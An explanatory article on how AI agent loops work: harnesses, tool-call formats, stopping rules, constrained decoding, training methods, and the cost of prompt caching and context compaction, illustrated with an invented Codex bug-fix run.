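# The Agent Loop: How Language Models Use Tools Step by Step, What Makes Them Stop, and What Broad Permissions Put at Risk

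## What an agent loop is

An AI agent is a language model that a computer program calls repeatedly until a task is done or something stops it early. By itself, a language model can only take in text and produce more text, so the program carries out actions such as opening a file or sending an email. Whenever the model's output contains a command in an agreed format, the program executes the command, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again with the longer text. Engineers call this cycle the agent loop. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex use it, as do assistants that research questions online or work through someone's inbox.

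Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through a small job. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to the README, the text file that introduces a software project to newcomers. The model's first output is a command to print the file. The program runs it, and the file's contents join the text. Bolin skips the middle of the job, but it might go like this: a second command lists the project's folders, so that the diagram can match the real code, and a third writes the diagram into the file. Then the model produces a plain message with no command in it, reporting that the diagram is there, and the program hands control back to the user. (Bolin's user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed.)

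The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what text comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each stored as an integer. The context is everything the model receives for one prediction: instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request, earlier commands and what they returned. The harness is the program around the model. Bolin often calls it "the agent", and other engineers call it a "scaffold". A tool is anything the harness offers to execute for the model, such as a command line or a web search. A tool call is the structured text in which the model names a tool and supplies its arguments, and the tool result is what the tool returns.

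A step is one round of reading the context, predicting a tool call, executing it and recording the result. A run is all the steps from the start of a task until control leaves the agent. The word "turn" causes confusion because Codex's engineers use it for a whole run, while some other products use it for a single step.

### The loop stated formally

The notation below adapts that of Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, one of the papers in which the loop took its present shape. Let $c_1$ be the context at the start of the run. At step $t$ the model's output $a_t$ is a random draw from a probability distribution that depends on the context:

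$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, and the model's weights hold it constant during the run. If $a_t$ contains a tool call, the harness executes it. The result $o_t$ depends on the state of the outside world, $s_t$, meaning the files, web pages and mailboxes that the tool can reach, and the execution may change that state:

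$$(o_t,\, s_{t+1}) = E(s_t, a_t)$$

The harness then appends both the call and the result to the context:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t,\, a_t,\, o_t)$$

Write $R_t$ for the condition that some stopping rule holds at step $t$, whether that is an output with no tool call or a cap on the number of steps. The run ends at the first such step:

$$T = \min\{t : R_t\}$$

For the README job as told above, $T = 4$, if the closing message counts as a last step in which nothing gets executed.

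The state $s_t$ does not appear in the first equation, so the model's predictions depend on the world only through the text of the tool results. If the command that writes the diagram fails and the result doesn't show the failure, the model continues as though the diagram existed. The harness also evaluates $R_t$. A closing message ends a Codex run because Codex's programmers made "no tool call" the condition for returning to the user; another harness could call the model again after the same message. A harness usually updates the context by appending to it, but it can also shorten or rewrite the record between steps.

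### Chatbots, workflows and other loops

A single chatbot reply is the case where $T = 1$ and the model calls no tools. Writing the reply already involves a small loop, because the model produces one token at a time and adds each token to the text before predicting the next. But while the model writes, nothing outside the text changes and no new information comes in. Many products that look like chatbots now search the web before they answer, so a chat window doesn't reliably show whether an agent loop is running.

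A workflow is harder to tell apart from an agent. Suppose a developer writes a program that takes each customer complaint, has a model summarise it, has the model assign it a label, and files it in the folder for that label. The program calls a model twice and uses a tool, and later steps build on earlier results, but the developer fixed the number and order of steps in advance. In an agent, the model's output determines which tool comes next and usually whether there is another step. The difference is a matter of degree, since a workflow can let the model's label pick between branches, and an agent's harness can force a test after every edit. As a rule of thumb, a system is a workflow if someone could write down its sequence of steps beforehand. They could then inspect that sequence for the worst thing it might do, whereas for an agent they would have to consider every sequence the tools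 allow.

The harness is an ordinary program loop. A script that shrinks every photo in a folder also repeats until a condition holds, but its programmer wrote the body of the loop, and two runs on identical folders do the same thing. An agent's commands are random draws, so two runs from the same starting text can differ from the first step. Partly for this reason, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, starts six independent runs on each of its test tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

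Training is also a loop, and the one newcomers most often confuse with an agent's run. In training, a program adjusts the model's weights after each batch of examples, so $\pi$ changes. During a run the weights stay fixed, and whatever the agent "learns" about a project is text in its context or in files it has written. If that text is deleted, the next run starts without that knowledge. Reinforcement learning combines the two loops. Developers have a model carry out many runs, score them, and change the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

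### Hard cases

When an agent stops halfway through a job to ask which of two folders the user meant, whether the run has ended depends on the harness. In Codex, it has. Bolin notes that the message that ends the loop may be a follow-up question, and the user's answer starts a new run whose context includes the record of the old one. A different harness could offer a tool for asking the user. The question would then be a tool call, the answer would be a tool result, and the run would be paused until the user replied. The user would see the same exchange either way, but with a cap of fifty steps per run, the count would restart from zero in the first design and continue in the second.

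Suppose a timer starts an agent every half hour to check an inbox. Under the definition, each start is a separate run that begins with a message from the timer instead of a person, and an ordinary program loop surrounds the agent loop. The model computes nothing between runs. The text the harness carries over determines what each run retains from earlier ones. Every run can end properly while the series continues forever, because the stopping rule for a run does not switch off the timer. If the agent has a tool for setting its own timers, the model's output determines whether there will be another run as well as another step.

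Delegation nests one loop inside another. The model in the parent run calls a tool that starts a second run, the subagent, with the same weights but a fresh context and its own stopping rule. The subagent's final message comes back as the tool result, so a hundred of its steps may take up one paragraph in the parent's record. Some harnesses let the parent continue while its subagents work, and the subagents may then keep running after the parent stops. This is no longer unusual. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, counts subagents together with the agents that researchers start directly. By October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

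### WebGPT and ReAct

In December 2021, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described an early system with nearly all of these parts. The team trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to answer long questions using a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, the visible part of the current page and a summary of its past actions, and had to reply with one command from a short list. It could search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, or quote a passage, which the harness saved as a reference. The harness ignored any other output but still deducted it from the model's allowance of actions. Pre-training had not taught GPT-3 this command format, so the team trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations they collected of people using the same browser.

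Browsing ended when the model issued an "End" command, when it used up its maximum number of actions (100 in the evaluations), or when the saved references reached a maximum total length. One variant of the "End" command led to the answer, while others marked the question as nonsense or controversial and skipped the answer. Otherwise, if there was at least one reference, the harness gave the model the question and the references and had it write the answer. WebGPT was therefore an agent loop followed by a fixed workflow step. The harness built a fresh context each time instead of appending steps to a growing record, and the summary was the only memory.

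People preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. That version sampled 64 answers to each question and submitted the one scored highest by a second model trained on human preferences. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what a single run could do.

ReAct, from Princeton and Google in October 2022, did away with most of the training. Yao and colleagues used Google's PaLM-540B with its weights frozen. They put six worked examples in the context for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, and three for FEVER, a set of claims to check. Each example repeated a cycle of thought, action and observation. A thought is free text in which the model reasons about what to do next, and it changes only the context. An action is a tool call, and an observation is its result. The model had three actions: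 "search" returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish" ended the run with an answer.

Yao and colleagues also capped runs at seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, because they found that more steps did not help. Only 0.84% and 1.33%, respectively, of the runs that reached a correct answer were as long as the cap. In one variant, if a run reached the cap without an answer, the model instead reasoned through the question 21 times without tools, and the majority answer was used. The team also read 50 failed HotpotQA runs and attributed 47% of them to faulty reasoning, which often involved the model repeating its previous thoughts and actions. A model in that state never produces "finish", so only the harness can end the run, which it does at the cap.

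Adding thoughts to actions raised the score slightly, from 25.7 to 27.4 on HotpotQA and from 58.9 to 60.9 on FEVER. The gains looked far larger on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for them. It traces the performance to how closely the worked examples resembled the test problems, and finds that swapping in synonyms could disrupt it. This is a serious objection to ReAct's account of why interleaved reasoning helps, but a much weaker objection to the loop, which does not need worked examples once developers train models to use tools. The Codex record that Bolin prints still has a piece of reasoning, then a tool call, then its output.

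### How far runs reach now

ReAct's runs stopped at seven steps, while a Codex run can include hundreds of tool calls. Step counts are a poor measure of difficulty, so current measurements use the time a person would need for the same task.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which appeared on November 18, applies that yardstick to tasks that the company's own researchers hand to agents. The figures, as set out in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), cover tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

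| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. OpenAI put the success rate from August to mid-October at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The company cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise since March could come from people getting better at choosing tasks for agents. "Without human intervention" is also a hard condition to meet. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one intervention. Many of those tasks probably consisted of several runs, with a person reading the result of one and starting the next.

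Agents can complete much longer tasks on benchmarks. METR measures this with the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do a task that METR expects an agent to complete half the time. The agent itself is typically several times faster. METR's older test suite became unreliable above 16 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

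A time horizon of a work week on a benchmark is hard to reconcile with a 50% success rate on tasks of two to four hours inside OpenAI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, and they need longer than a researcher who knows the code, but this seems unlikely to account for a factor of 33. The tasks also differ. METR's original suite consists of self-contained problems that a program can score, while a researcher's request often doesn't specify what a good result would be. METR's November update included a few of these less clearly specified tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according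 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

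## One step of the loop, from context to command to result

Every step of a run consists of the same few operations on text. Codex is a good example because OpenAI publishes the harness's source code and documents the format of its requests. OpenAI is less open about the exact tokens its current commercial models produce and how it trained them to work in Codex. The evidence on those points comes from OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download, and from other groups' papers.

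### What goes into the context

Codex sends a structured request to the Responses API, the interface through which programs use OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's server turns that request into the context. In the order that Bolin gives, the model receives:

1. a system message, whose content OpenAI's server controls
2. the definitions of the available tools
3. Codex's general instructions for the model
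4. a permissions note, which describes the sandbox and when to ask the user before running a command
5. any standing instructions from the user's settings and project files
6. a note on the local environment, giving the current folder and the command-line program in use
7. the user's message

Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give its content. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier output). The environment note has the role "user" even though the harness wrote it. A role is only a label in the text, so the model follows this ranking only as far as it has been trained to.

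The general instructions can recommend specific tools. In the version that OpenAI publishes for its GPT-5.3-Codex model, one line recommends the search program `rg` over `grep` because it is faster, and another recommends a dedicated file-reading tool over the shell command `cat`. Like the rest of the context, these lines make some commands more likely than others, but they don't disable any.

### A tool definition, a call and a result

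Codex's most important tool is the shell, which runs a command line on the user's computer. Its definition looks roughly like this, with the description reworded:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "shell",
  "description": "Run a command line and give back what it prints",
  "strict": false,
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "command": {"type": "string"},
      "workdir": {"type": "string"},
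      "timeout_ms": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["command"]
  }
}
```

The part under "parameters" is a schema, which describes the form the arguments must take. Here the command is required, while the folder to run it in and the time limit are optional. The code that runs the command is in the harness, not in the definition. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* says that the server inserts the definitions into the system message and bills them as input tokens. The model therefore has only the name, description and schema to work from. The guide suggests checking a definition by asking whether an intern could use the function correctly with the same information.

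Suppose a user has asked Codex to repair a small program called `primes.py`. The model's output includes a tool call, and the harness executes it and appends a result:

```json
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_01", "name": "shell",
 "arguments": "{\"command\": \"cat primes.py\", \"workdir\": \"/Users/ana/primes\"}"}

{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_01",
 "output": "def is_prime(n): ..."}
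```

The two items share a call identifier. One output may contain several calls, and without the identifier it could be unclear which result belongs to which call. The arguments arrive as a string that itself contains structured data, hence the backslashes, so the harness has to parse the string before it can use the command. On the next request Codex sends all the earlier items again, unchanged, with these two at the end, along with any reasoning the model produced before the call. (Keeping the earlier items identical also lets the server reuse computation.)

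In Bolin's example, the definition gives the command as a list of strings, but the sample call passes a single string. Codex's format has probably been changing. A copy of the instructions for GPT-5.1, in *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1 (#6588)*, uses a list, whereas *The Official Codex Prompting Guide* (2026), a walkthrough of OpenAI's advice from April, recommends a string. The model's output also doesn't have to match the schema, because "strict" is set to false.

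### Predicting a command one token at a time

The model produces a tool call by the same method as a sentence. At each position it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The server draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a whole command as a product. In the notation used earlier, with $a_{t,k}$ for the $k$-th token of the output at step $t$:

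$$\pi(a_t \mid c_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{|a_t|} \pi(a_{t,k} \mid c_t, a_{t,<k})$$

If the model gave each correct token in a 30-token command a probability of 0.99, the whole command would come out right only 74% of the time. Real commands are more reliable than this because most of their tokens are close to certain once the first few are chosen. After `cat pri`, for example, the rest of the file name is nearly certain. The risk is mainly at a few positions, such as the tool's name, the first word of the command and the start of a path.

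Some tokens stand for structure instead of text. OpenAI (2025) documents them in its guide to the harmony response format, the message format it trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on. OpenAI modeled the format on its Responses API, so its commercial models may well use something similar.

| What the token marks | Token number |
|---|---|
| Start of a message | 200006 |
| Name of a channel comes next | 200005 |
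| Data type of the arguments comes next | 200003 |
| End of the header, start of the content | 200008 |
| End of a message | 200007 |
| End of a tool call | 200012 |
| End of the final answer | 200002 |

In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model first writes a short message on the "analysis" channel, which holds its reasoning. It then starts a second message on the "commentary" channel. The header names the weather function as the recipient and JSON as the data type, and the content is one argument, the city. The model ends the message with token 200012, and the server stops generating tokens. Software then parses the message, the function runs, and the harness adds the output as a new message with the function as its author. The harness then opens another message, where the model's next prediction begins.

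Token 200002 also stops generation, but it marks a finished answer. Whether the loop continues can therefore depend on which of two special tokens the model generates, and later training strongly influences that. The format has no field for a call identifier, so the surrounding software presumably adds one for these models.

A harness has to reproduce the format its model learned. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that a wrongly formatted prompt will at least make function calling worse. Formats differ between developers. For example, Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model, writes its tool calls between XML tags, according to *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026).

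The harness can only execute what it can parse. Golubev and colleagues print two outputs in which an untrained model gave a plan that a person could easily have followed but the harness could not run. In one, the model worked out a sensible edit but labelled the block "edit" instead of "command", so the harness found nothing to run. In the other, the model wrote commands to create a file, fill it and run it in a single output, but this harness accepted only one command per step.

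### Constrained decoding

A schema in the context makes a well-formed call more likely without guaranteeing it. To get a guarantee, the server has to intervene while it draws tokens. At each position, software works out the set $A_k$ of tokens that could still lead to a valid call, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales what is left:

$$p'_v = \frac{p_v}{\sum_{u \in A_k} p_u} \quad \text{for } v \in A_k, \qquad p'_v = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

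If a schema allows only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" as a unit, the server can draw only tokens that begin one of those words after the opening quotation mark. OpenAI calls this strict mode and recommends leaving it on, though strict mode doesn't support every feature of the schema language. If a developer doesn't specify the setting and the schema is incompatible with strict mode, the Responses API falls back to best-effort calls. Developers can also supply their own grammar for tools that take free text.

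A tool call can follow a grammar and still be wrong. One grammar in OpenAI's guide, for saving timestamps such as August 7th 2025 at 10AM, accepts a month, a day of one or two digits, a year and an hour. It therefore also accepts February 99th 2025 at 10AM. A stricter grammar could exclude that date, but no grammar could exclude August 8th when the user asked for the 7th, because August 8th is a valid date that doesn't match the request.

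The guarantee is even weaker for the shell tool, since a schema tends to rule out less when the tool can do more. Its schema accepts any string as a command, including both `cat primes.py` and a command that deletes the folder.

Rescaling can also make the output worse. Suppose the model gives 99% of its probability to tokens that the grammar forbids. The server must then choose from the remaining 1%, and the text continues from a point the model would rarely have reached without the grammar. OpenAI's guide says the resulting output may run on or repeat itself, and calls it "syntactically valid" but "semantically wrong".

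Developers can design a schema so that bad calls are impossible to express. The guide's example of a poor design is a light switch with separate true-or-false arguments for "on" and "off", which allows a call that sets both to true. The guide also suggests that the program fill in any argument it already has, such as an order number, instead of leaving the model to copy it.

### How models learn to issue tool calls

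Training usually starts with imitation. Developers collect transcripts of successful tool use and adjust the weights so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens in them. The important detail is which tokens count. With $x_i$ for the $i$-th token of a transcript, the quantity that training reduces is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i m_i \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The mask $m_i$ is 1 for tokens that the model should learn to produce (reasoning, tool calls, final answers) and 0 for user messages and tool results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts particular weight on this mask, since most of the tokens in an agent's transcript come from tools. The results stay in the context, so the model learns to act on them. If they counted towards the loss, training would also reward the model for writing tool results itself, which is the harness's job.

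Training on good transcripts can make a model much better at using tools. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,395 transcripts of runs whose outcomes had been confirmed by an automatic check. Its score on τ²-bench, a test of multi-step tool use, rose from 52.4 to 85.1. The team then restored saved states from the middle of runs and had the model try alternative calls from the same point. Training it to prefer the calls that led to verified success added another 3.1 points.

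Imitation can teach a model only what the transcripts contain, and most recipes follow it with reinforcement learning on whole runs. Golubev and colleagues studied both stages, starting with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model that solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with hidden tests. Its main problem was badly formatted commands. The team ran the model ten times on each of 7,249 other bugs and kept the 6,548 runs whose final code passed the tests. They then trained it on those runs, masking any step in which the harness had reported a format error. The score rose to 20%. Since the model had learned only from its own runs, much of the gain probably came from more reliable formatting.

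In the second stage the model attempted each bug ten times per round. A run scored $R = 1$ if the final code passed the tests and 0 if it did not, less a penalty for taking many steps. The program then compared each run $i$ with the others on the same bug:

$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = \frac{R^{(i)} - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's average score and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. The actual formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator. If two runs out of ten pass and the penalty doesn't apply, $\bar{R} = 0.2$ and $\sigma_R = 0.4$, so each passing run gets an advantage of 2 and each failing run gets −0.5. Training raises the probability of every token the model produced in the passing runs and lowers it for those in the failing runs. The changes are proportional to the advantage, within limits that keep any single update small. When all ten runs score the same, the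 program drops the group because there is nothing to compare.

This raised the model's score to 35.7% with a context of 65,000 tokens, and further training with a context of 131,000 tokens and twice as many steps raised it to 39.0%. The second gain may not generalize well. On two sets of newer bugs, the longer-context training moved the score from 36.5% to 35.0% and from 31.2% to 31.7%, and both changes are within the margin of error.

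One weakness of the method is that it gives every token in a run the same advantage. As *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out, a score for the whole run cannot distinguish the step that found the faulty code from a later edit that broke the fix. Averaged over thousands of runs, training should still make useful steps more likely relative to useless ones, but slowly. Yuan and colleagues' method assigns credit more directly by trying alternatives from one saved state, provided that the state can be restored exactly.

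Some of the improvement from training can be familiarity with a particular harness rather than skill at the task. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, inside several unmodified harnesses, including Codex, by placing a program between the harness and the model to record the exact tokens of every call. Before training, the model solved 34.6% of SWE-bench Verified in Qwen Code, the harness made by Qwen's own developers, and 3.8% in Codex, with the same weights and the same bugs to fix. Training in Codex raised the Codex score to 26.4%, while training in Qwen Code raised the Qwen Code score by only 0.6 points. A large part of the Codex gain must therefore come from the model learning an unfamiliar way of issuing commands. Even after training, it did worse in Codex than it had in Qwen Code before training.

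Familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone, on about 6,000 examples, raised the larger Qwen3.5-9B from 41.8% to 56.4% on the same benchmark. A model that starts at 41.8% can already issue working commands. Some developers train across several harnesses so that the skill will carry over, as *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes, but there is little evidence that this works. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found gains of less than one percentage point over imitation in the four harnesses used for training, and no significant gain in a fifth. However, the model solved only about 6% of the bugs, so it may have been too weak for a fair test.

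OpenAI has not disclosed the training recipe for Codex, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). But it states in its *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* that it trained the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini to use tools while reasoning.

### A bug fix in three steps

The run below is invented but follows Codex's format. Its bug is a variant of one in a demonstration that Golubev and colleagues wrote for their agent. The context begins with items 1 to 6 of the list above. The environment note gives the folder as `/Users/ana/primes` and the command-line program as `zsh`. In item 7, the user reports that `primes.py` prints 4, 6, 8 and 9 as prime numbers and asks for a fix. The listings leave out the model's reasoning and the call identifiers to save space.

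The request doesn't include the program, so the most useful first command is one that prints it. After step 1 the context is:

```
1-7   (unchanged)
8     call     shell: cat primes.py
9     result   def is_prime(n):
                   limit = int(n ** 0.5)
                   return n > 1 and all(n % d for d in range(2, limit))

               print([n for n in range(14) if is_prime(n)])
```

The program tries to divide each number by everything from 2 up to its square root. In Python, however, a range stops just short of its upper limit, so for 9 the program tries 2 and never gets to 3. Adding 1 to the limit fixes it. The model's next command makes that change with `sed`, a find-and-replace program, and then runs the result. After step 2:

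```
1-9   (unchanged)
10    call     shell: sed -i '' 's/0.5)/0.5) + 1/' primes.py && python primes.py
11    result   zsh: command not found: python
```

Many Macs have Python only under the name `python3`, and nothing in items 1 to 9 showed that. Once the error is in the context, another command beginning with `python primes.py` becomes unlikely and one beginning with `python3` becomes likely, because that retry commonly follows this error in the text models train on. Without the error text, the model would probably have continued as though the program had run, so harnesses pass errors on as ordinary results. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of an open-source agent framework, describes the same design, in which a failed tool call goes back to the model as an error result and doesn't end the loop.

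After step 3:

```
1-11  (unchanged)
12    call     shell: python3 primes.py
13    result   [2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13]
```

The list is right, and the next output can be a closing message with no tool call.

### Wrong tool, wrong arguments, misread result

The same bug fix could have gone wrong in several ways. At step 1 the model might have chosen the wrong tool, such as using web search to look for code that finds prime numbers. The call would have been valid and the results accurate, but they would have contained nothing about the user's file, so any edit based on them would have been a guess. Strands Agents attributes persistent errors of this kind mostly to overlapping tool descriptions, and OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

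The model can choose a suitable tool but give it the wrong arguments. Suppose that at step 2 it had used `sed` to replace `sqrt(n)`, which is how many programs write a square root. That text doesn't occur in `primes.py`, and when `sed` finds no match, it changes nothing, prints nothing and reports success. The schema wouldn't catch the mistake, which would become apparent only when the program ran and printed 4, 6, 8 and 9 again.

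A misread result is harder to spot because the earlier call and its result are both valid, and the fault appears in what the model does next. Item 11 shows an error about the missing `python` but nothing about the edit. The `&&` runs the second half of the command only if the first half succeeded, so the edit must already have been made. A model that thought the whole line had failed might rerun it with `python3` instead of `python`. The file still contains the search text `0.5)`, so `sed` would add 1 a second time. The program would then test whether 2 is divisible by 2, treat it as not prime, and print `[3, 5, 7, 11, 13]`.

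Whether a mistake counts as a wrong tool or a wrong argument depends on how the developer divides up the tools. Suppose a model edits a file when it should read it. If the harness has separate tools for reading, editing and running files, the model has chosen the wrong tool. With a single shell tool, the same mistake is a wrong argument, because the model chooses between `cat` and `sed` inside the command string.

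Some evaluations score these faults separately. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning and compared it with the far larger Kimi-K2 Thinking on the benchmark MCPBench. "Grounding" in the table roughly means whether the model's statements are based on what the tools returned.

| | Small model, before | Small model, after | Kimi-K2 Thinking |
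|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool | 3.82 | 5.10 | 4.84 |
| Accuracy of arguments | 4.10 | 5.30 | 4.72 |
| Grounding | 3.02 | 4.61 | 4.40 |
| Fulfilment of the task | 2.33 | 2.84 | 4.11 |

After training, the small model scored higher than Kimi-K2 on all three measures of individual steps but was still much worse at completing the task. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* also tried a different judge model to supply the training rewards. The model trained with that judge scored lower on tool choice, arguments and grounding, but slightly higher, at 3.02, on fulfilling the task.

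## How the growing record affects cost and later steps

Over the three steps of the bug fix, the context grew from seven items to thirteen, and Codex sent all of it to the server every time because a language model usually keeps nothing from one call to the next. OpenAI's interface offers an option to store the conversation on the server, so that the harness sends only what is new. Bolin explains that Codex leaves it off, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to support customers who don't let OpenAI store their data. The option would reduce network traffic but wouldn't shorten the model's input.

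### The cost of resending

Suppose the context starts at $c$ tokens and each step adds $g$ tokens of reasoning, commands and results. The input at step $k$ is then $c + (k-1)g$ tokens, and over a run of $n$ steps the harness sends

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(c + (k-1)g\bigr) = nc + \frac{g\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

With $c = 5{,}000$, $g = 1{,}000$ and $n = 100$, the first term is 500,000 and the second is 4,950,000. The harness sends 5.45 million tokens in total, although the last input is only 104,000 tokens long. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so the harness would send 20.9 million tokens in a run of 200 steps, nearly four times as many.

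A real record grows unevenly, and the cost of a run depends partly on when long outputs arrive. If a command prints a long log at step 5 of a 100-step run, the harness sends that log 95 times, compared with five times if the command runs at step 95.

### Caching the unchanged part

Nearly all of this text is the same from one request to the next. When a model processes a token, it calculates intermediate values, which OpenAI's documentation calls key-value states, and uses them again when processing later tokens. With prompt caching, the server can save these values for the beginning of an input, called the prefix, and load them when another request begins with exactly the same tokens. Only 104,000 of the 5.45 million tokens in the example are new when the harness sends them, so with a perfect cache the model would process about 2% of the total.

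The saving in money is slightly smaller because providers charge for writing to the cache and for reading from it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a page of the company's documentation, gives the prices for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Applied to the example, they give:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cache: all input | 5,450,000 | $8.00 | $43.60 |
| Perfect cache: tokens written | 104,000 | $10.00 | $1.04 |
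| Perfect cache: tokens read | 5,346,000 | $0.20 | $1.07 |

The run's input costs $2.11 with the cache and $43.60 without it, and the model's output costs extra in both cases. Bolin says that cache hits make the cost of running the model linear in the length of the run instead of quadratic. The cost isn't quite linear, because the number of tokens read from the cache still grows with the square of the number of steps, but the price per cached token is so low that this matters only in long runs. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cache reads on most of its recent models and a twentieth on its newest ones.

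*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller savings on actual runs. The agents started with 10,000 tokens of instructions and answered research questions by searching the web. Caching reduced the cost by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Caching the instructions alone saved about as much as caching everything, because the instructions made up so much of each input. In a coding run with hundreds of steps, the growing record would make up most of the input, so caching it should save more.

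The cache works only if the prefix matches exactly. Changing one token makes the saved values useless for everything after it, so harnesses put the text that changes least at the front. Anthropic orders requests this way in Claude Code, its coding agent. In Codex, according to Bolin, the cache can miss if the user switches models, changes the sandbox settings or moves to another folder mid-conversation. A bug in an early version also listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which caused misses even though the tools were the same.

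Codex avoids many of these misses by appending. If the user moves to another folder, Codex adds a second environment note at the end and leaves the first in place. The context then contains two contradictory notes, and the model has to follow the later one.

Putting a timestamp at the top of the instructions is a particularly expensive mistake. If it changes with every request, the input never matches the cache, and the server may write the whole input to the cache again at each step. At Fable's prices, the example would then cost $54.50, more than it costs with no caching.

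Entries also expire, by default five minutes after the start of the last request that used them on Anthropic's service. If the agent runs a test suite that takes ten minutes, the entry expires before the next request. At step 100 of the example, the miss raises the cost of the input from about 3 cents to $1.04. Anthropic offers a one-hour lifetime at a higher price per write, and OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes on its newer models.

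### When the context window fills

Caching lowers the cost of a long context but doesn't shorten it. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting input and output. The window is 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex and about a million for several other models from 2026. The example run would fill the 400,000-token window after about 395 steps, and a run that reads long files would fill it much sooner.

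The simplest remedy is truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest part of the record. This costs nothing, but the oldest part usually includes the user's request and any conditions on it. A harness can instead clear only old tool results, leaving the calls and a note that the output is gone. This keeps the user's words, although the model may have to reread some files.

In most coding agents, when the context nears its limit, the harness asks the model to summarise the work so far, then replaces the record with the summary. Codex first did this only when the user typed a command. It now shortens the record automatically once it passes a set length, using a service on OpenAI's server that returns a shorter list of items. One of these items is encrypted, and Bolin says it preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Users can't read the encrypted item to check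 whether an instruction is missing, as they could with an ordinary summary.

Compaction, which means replacing a long context with a shorter one, also limits the cost. If the harness returned the context to its starting size after step 50, the 100-step example would send 2.95 million tokens, plus those used for the summary, instead of 5.45 million. The cache has to start again from the first changed token, but the new prefix is short.

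*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information discarded by compaction no longer reaches the model in later steps. The agent can often recover facts about its work by rereading its files. But if a user typed "don't touch the payments folder" an hour ago, that instruction may exist only in the context.

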